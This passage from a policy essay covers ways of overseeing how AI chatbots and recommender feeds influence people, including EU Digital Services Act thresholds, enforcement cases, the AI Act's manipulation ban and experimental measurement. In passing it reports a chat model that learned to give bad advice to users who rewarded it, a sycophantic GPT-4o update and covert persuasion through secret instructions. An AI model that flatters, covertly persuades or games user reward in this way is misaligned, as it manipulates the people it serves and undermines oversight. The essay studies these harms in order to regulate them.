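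"Unknown" is also different from zero. Codex may have little effect on its users' politics, since they mostly give it work to do, but it could be changing which skills they keep or which software they choose. If the table left out Codex's empty cells, it would show only its autonomy level and a rough idea of its reach, and readers might conclude that nothing else about it was worth knowing. Reach should be the easiest gap to fill, because OpenAI and X already count their users.

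## Oversight based on influence instead of autonomy

Filling in a profile like that takes months of experiments, so regulators need a simpler way to decide which systems to examine. Autonomy level is a reasonable criterion for agents that spend money or run code. There are four other candidate criteria for influence on people.

| Possible trigger | A system it would catch | A system it could miss |
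|---|---|---|
| Reach | A feed with 100 million users | A companion chatbot with 400,000 lonely users |
| Measured effect | X's algorithm, which moved attitudes by 0.12 SD | Any system that nobody has tested |
| Subject matter | A chatbot for medical or relationship advice | A general assistant with a hidden political slant |
| Users' vulnerability | An app for people in crisis | A feed that slightly changes millions of ordinary adults |

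Reach is the easiest trigger to apply, and it lets a regulator act before anyone has proved harm. But it is crude, because a map app and a political feed can have the same number of users. A measured effect is much closer to what a regulator cares about, but someone has to run an experiment to measure it. Companies would then have a good reason not to test their products for influence, since an untested product would never set off the trigger.

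Some evidence supports using subject matter as a trigger for oversight. In the study of Claude conversations, potential for disempowerment was far more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software. But people discuss both subjects with the same assistant, so this trigger suits particular features or conversations better than whole products. Users' vulnerability also matters because averages can hide harm to a few people, as with the chat model that learned to give bad advice only to the simulated users who rewarded it.

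These triggers can work in sequence. A regulator can find out early how many people use a product, what they use it for, and roughly who they are. It can use that information to decide which companies must measure their products' influence, and then use the results to decide what a company has to change.

### The 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act already bases its strictest rules on a service's reach, regardless of its autonomy level. These rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates each service, and the extra duties start four months later.

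Under the text the Council of the EU (2022) adopted, a designated company must assess at least once a year how its service, including the design of its recommenders, could harm elections, public health, children and users' mental wellbeing, among other things. It must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, such as changing the recommender.

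The harms only have to be "actual or foreseeable", so the Commission doesn't need an experiment before it can act. The drawback is that a company can also write its whole assessment without one, because the articles on risk don't require it to compare its users with a control group.

Every year the company also pays for an independent audit. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. An audit can still be narrow. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how YouTube's auditors changed the recommender's settings, compared its output before and after, and concluded that the settings worked. The paper objects that such a check may miss whether users understand the settings or notice any difference. The check also doesn't measure whether the recommender changes users.

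Outside researchers could do that with the right data. Academics who are independent of commercial interests can apply for "vetted" status, and a national regulator can then require the company to give them data for studying these risks. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose an alternative. Researchers at nonprofits can also get data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

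### Enforcement so far

By 6 November 2026, the European Commission had listed three fines under the DSA: €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July 2026. None was for changing what people believe or want. X's fine concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising repository and researchers' access to public data. Temu and AliExpress are marketplaces, where the Commission's main concern has been illegal products.

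In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) listed personalised recommenders alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Meta can contest these findings before the Commission decides. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The article calls the legal basis contestable.

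In November the Commission went further with TikTok, objecting that the "For You" feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more someone interacts with them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had neither analysed them properly nor set adequate safeguards. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

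The published summary describes what the feed shows and how that could affect people, but it reports no measured change in anyone. The experiments on X and the six-month test of alternative feeds found no significant effect on average wellbeing, though their participants were mostly ordinary adults. A feed could seriously harm a small number of depressed teenagers without noticeably changing the average. The Commission's case is plausible for that group, and TikTok could test it by giving a random sample of users a feed that limits repetition.

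### What ChatGPT's designation covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Brandstätter and Tar (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*, describe it as the first standalone AI service that the Commission supervises directly under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission was already scrutinizing another chatbot, Grok, through X, the platform it belongs to. It opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026.

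ChatGPT's reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU exceed TikTok's 135.9 million and X's 115.1 million, although each company does its own counting. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the ChatGPT figure covers only people who use the search function. In many conversations, ChatGPT never searches the web. If someone asks whether to leave her husband and the model replies from its training alone, it isn't obvious that she has used a search engine.

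Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that her conversation could be covered, because companies have to assess risks from their service "and its related systems", and the chat function could count as a related system. They also argue that an assessment of search should examine the underlying model anyway, since its design affects which sources ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites. That seems right for search, but it would be odd if OpenAI had to study how ChatGPT summarizes news about divorce but not how it advises people to divorce. There is a precedent for the narrower reading, which would cover only search, because the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service.

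The designation also lets researchers request data from OpenAI. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could begin to fill the "unknown" cells in ChatGPT's profile, although data alone won't provide a control group.

### A feed without profiling

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that very large platforms and search engines must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to predict things such as someone's interests.

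Companies can offer a feed without profiling and still make it hard to keep. On Facebook and Instagram, the profiled feed came back whenever a user reopened the app or moved between sections. In October 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, won a court order requiring Meta to remember users' choice of feed and make the option easy to find. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design* that Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, then released them in the Netherlands about three months after the ruling. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a similar complaint about YouTube.

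Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the option if they get it. Some participants in Gauthier's experiment had already chosen X's chronological feed, so some people do. The option seems less likely to undo any influence, since switching existing users to a chronological feed in the experiment had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. It may help new users most, but few of them are likely to look for it on their first day, so the default matters more than the option to change it.

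For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a mode without memory of the user. The five-day experiment on relationship advice suggests this wouldn't change much, since people grew more willing to follow the chatbot's advice whether or not it had any information about them.

### Bans on manipulation and rules for companions

Unlike the DSA, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain effects regardless of how many users a system has. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities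 that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The requirement that people would have decided otherwise is a legal version of Dahl's comparison. Together, the conditions are hard to meet. A chatbot that used invented facts to talk a confused pensioner into giving up her savings could well meet them. X's algorithm probably wouldn't on the present evidence, because a small average shift in political attitudes doesn't show that anyone's ability to decide was impaired or that anyone suffered significant harm. The ban suits cases of severe harm to identifiable people but does little to address slight changes in millions of people.

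The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risk. They can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The manipulation covered is mainly the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

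These duties normally apply to a model because of the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and the Act's criteria include both the model's level of autonomy and its number of registered users. European law therefore already treats the two as separate reasons for concern.

American states have started by regulating according to users' vulnerability and the type of product. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements on suicide and disclosure. For users the operator knows to be minors, it adds a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Neither law has a minimum number of users, so both cover small companies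 that the DSA's strictest rules would not.

An early version of the California bill would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged. Legislators removed that provision, the part of the bill that most directly addressed how a companion shapes what its users want. A reminder that the companion is software may help someone who has forgotten, but most users already know, and the reminder wouldn't reveal secret instructions like those in the universal basic income experiment.

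### How the AI companies treat persuasion

Leading AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model. In 2025, two of these companies made opposite changes to how their frameworks treat persuasion.

| Company | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One of four tracked risks in its December 2023 framework; removed in April 2025 and left to usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse |
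| Google DeepMind | No threshold at first; added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 policy, but considered it too poorly understood to include in its commitments |

Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework partly because the framework is for severe harms that call for safeguards before launch. It prefers to handle persuasion through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

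OpenAI's view has some merit, because laboratory tests of persuasiveness are poor predictors of influence in ordinary use, as the universal basic income experiment suggests. But usage rules are aimed at customers who misuse a model, and the best-documented case of unwanted influence at OpenAI, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, involved no such customer. The update came out ten days after the company revised its framework. The old framework probably wouldn't have stopped it either, since OpenAI used it to assess how persuasive a model could be, not how readily it agreed with people.

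All of these thresholds depend on what a model can do, just as "Levels of AGI" rates potential rather than deployment. A company could double its users without having to run a new test under any of these thresholds. That makes sense for weapons or cyberattacks, because one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm, but it makes less sense for sycophancy, where the harm grows with use.

### Trials, holdouts and outside experiments

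Before release, a company can randomly assign people to the old or new version of a model, let them use it for a few days and compare what they believe and decide afterwards. How many people it needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to catch. For a simple comparison of two groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations takes about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group.

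| Effect to detect | Size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation about universal basic income | 0.36 SD | About 120 |
| X's algorithm after seven weeks | 0.12 SD | About 1,100 |
| Eight weeks of covert chat | 0.034 SD | About 13,600 |
| The invented feed's shift of 0.02 points | 0.007 SD | About 330,000 |

A trial with a few hundred people can therefore detect only blatant persuasion. It also has to measure more than users' approval, which didn't reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update.

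Detecting smaller or slower effects requires a permanent holdout group. The DSA doesn't explicitly require one, but it lets the Commission demand that platforms explain how they test their algorithms and hand over data needed to check compliance. A company that already runs such tests may therefore have to disclose the results. Requiring platforms with large feeds to keep a holdout group and publish its results would be a modest extension of these rules. The cost would be small for a company that already experiments on millions of people to raise watch time by a fraction of a percent.

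Researchers can check a company's own results by running experiments without the platform's consent. They have done this on X and Google with browser extensions, but extensions can't change what people see in phone apps, where much of the use happens. The DSA's access rules don't solve this, because they give researchers a right to data but no right to change the feed for some users. Lawmakers could give vetted researchers the right to change the feeds of participants who have agreed.

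A cheaper method is to run test accounts and record what the feed shows them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) collected 7,095 TikTok videos over ten days using three pairs of test accounts. It found that minors still got advertising matched to their interests, through influencer and branded content that the DSA's definition of an advertisement doesn't cover. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but large enough to reveal the gap in the definition.

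Test accounts are less dependable for general claims about a feed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) found that TikTok often steered accounts interested in climate change or vaccines back towards neutral material. On US politics, its recommendations drifted towards videos that opposed the account's stance, whereas earlier studies had found a push to the right. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such findings reproduce poorly and soon go out of date. Test accounts also have no opinions to change, so researchers can use them to measure exposure but not influence.

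### Logs of ranking and prompt changes

These findings go out of date partly because companies keep changing their systems, as Meta did during the 2020 election experiments, and outsiders may not find out. A dated log of changes to ranking rules, reward signals and a chatbot's standing instructions would help. If users' opinions shifted in March, an investigator could see what the company had changed in February. A log would also be the most direct way to expose covert persuasion. For example, anyone who read the secret instructions to argue about universal basic income would have understood the plan.

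A log entry for a new model version tells readers little about how the model will behave, because training can produce a slant that nobody recorded. Companies can also fail to update their records when their software changes. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note that this problem is familiar from ordinary documentation and expect it to be worse for agents, whose components often belong to several companies. They argue that records support oversight only if they show who controlled each part of the work and when someone could have intervened.

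### Several answers instead of one

Design can also reduce a system's influence directly. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's single answer hides a choice about which perspectives to include. A search engine returns a list of sources that users have to compare, while a chatbot usually presents one synthesis. Disputing that synthesis takes effort and some skill at prompting. The paper does not test an alternative design on people.

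One remedy is for the chatbot to give several answers, such as the best case for refinancing a mortgage and the best case against. This helps only if the answers differ. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models from different companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two. The order of the answers also influences people, as the experiment on Google's results showed, so a chatbot that always listed the case for refinancing first would still be steering them. It could randomize the order when it has no good reason to prefer one answer.

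Another option is to return the decision to the user. A chatbot could ask what someone values before it makes a recommendation, or present the evidence without making one. The best support for this is the finding that people settle for less evidence when software recommends an answer. Accuracy didn't suffer, though, so the argument rests on how people reach their decisions rather than how good those decisions are.

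Neither design suits every question. Someone with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance rather than given three perspectives. Companies also have a commercial reason to resist these designs, because people rate confident, agreeable advisors highly. Returning a decision to someone protects them only if they can see what the system left out, and human approval has the same weakness elsewhere.

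### Harmless giants and harmful small services

The most common complaint about reach triggers is that they burden services that do little harm. Wikipedia has 151.1 million monthly users in the EU and has had the same designation as TikTok since 2023, though it doesn't rank articles to keep people scrolling. Google Maps and the fashion retailer Zalando are also designated. Amazon went to court over this in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), asking the EU's General Court to annul its designation or at least free it from having to offer recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

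The DSA reduces the burden in a few ways. Risk assessments must be proportionate to the risks, so Wikipedia's can be much shorter than TikTok's. The Commission's annual fee can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A designation also ends if a service stays below the threshold for a year, as happened to the adult site Stripchat in 2025. Audits are still a real cost for a nonprofit. A fairer rule would exempt a large service from most of the later duties once good experiments had found little influence. This would also give companies a reason to run those experiments.

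The opposite complaint, that a size threshold misses small but harmful products, is harder to answer. Suppose a companion app with 400,000 users makes one in 20 of them seriously dependent, while a feed with 100 million users does the same to one in 5,000. Each harms 20,000 people, but the app has less than a hundredth of the users needed to trigger the DSA's strictest rules. Lowering the threshold to 400,000 would bring in a vast number of shops and forums. It makes more sense to add a second trigger for products that invite emotional attachment or serve vulnerable people, as New York and California have done, and to keep the duties light enough for a small company. Such a company could test for warning signs and report serious incidents without paying for a year-long experiment.

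### Policing opinion

Governments could use rules on influence against their opponents. The DSA requires companies to assess "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and a government that disliked a protest movement could easily decide that the movement's posts have such effects. This seems to me the most serious objection, because better ways to measure political influence also make it more tempting to direct that influence.

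For X's algorithm, regulation might stop at requiring disclosure and choice. A regulator could require the company to publish the finding that the algorithm moves people towards conservative positions, and to offer another feed, so that people could decide for themselves. If the regulator ordered X to cancel the shift, it would have to decide how conservative X's users ought to be. The chronological feed isn't a neutral standard for this, since it also affects what people see and favours accounts that post often.

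The crisis mechanism is the part of the Act most open to abuse. When there is a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can require very large services to take measures against it, but only if a board of national regulators recommends this. The measures must be public, the company chooses which ones to use, and they lapse after three months unless the Commission extends them for up to three more. These are real safeguards, but three months can cover much of an election campaign.

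Less intrusive powers are often enough. During the Romanian elections in December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data, which protected evidence without dictating what the company showed people. Duties to measure, publish and offer users a choice are similarly low-risk. Orders about particular opinions are much riskier, and courts should have to approve them if they are allowed at all.

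### Privacy

Measuring influence means recording what people believe before and after they use a system, and those records are sensitive. Jenkins and colleagues describe a related paradox, in which the logs that make an AI system accountable can also become a form of surveillance. For example, a medical agent needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in layers, strictly limiting who can open each layer, and storing routine data for less time than evidence of an incident.

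Influence is somewhat easier to measure privately than individual errors, because researchers need only group averages. A platform can randomly assign feeds, invite some users in each group to take a voluntary survey, and publish only the difference between the groups' averages. People who decline to answer can bias the result, particularly if one feed makes users more suspicious of surveys. Language models can grade chat transcripts, as in the study of Claude conversations.

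If rules require extra protection for vulnerable users, a company may try to identify which of its users are depressed, and it could then use that list to sell them things. Safer defaults for everyone, such as a feed that limits how many videos about self-harm it shows in a row, avoid the need for a list. They inconvenience other users little and also protect people whose distress the company would have failed to detect.
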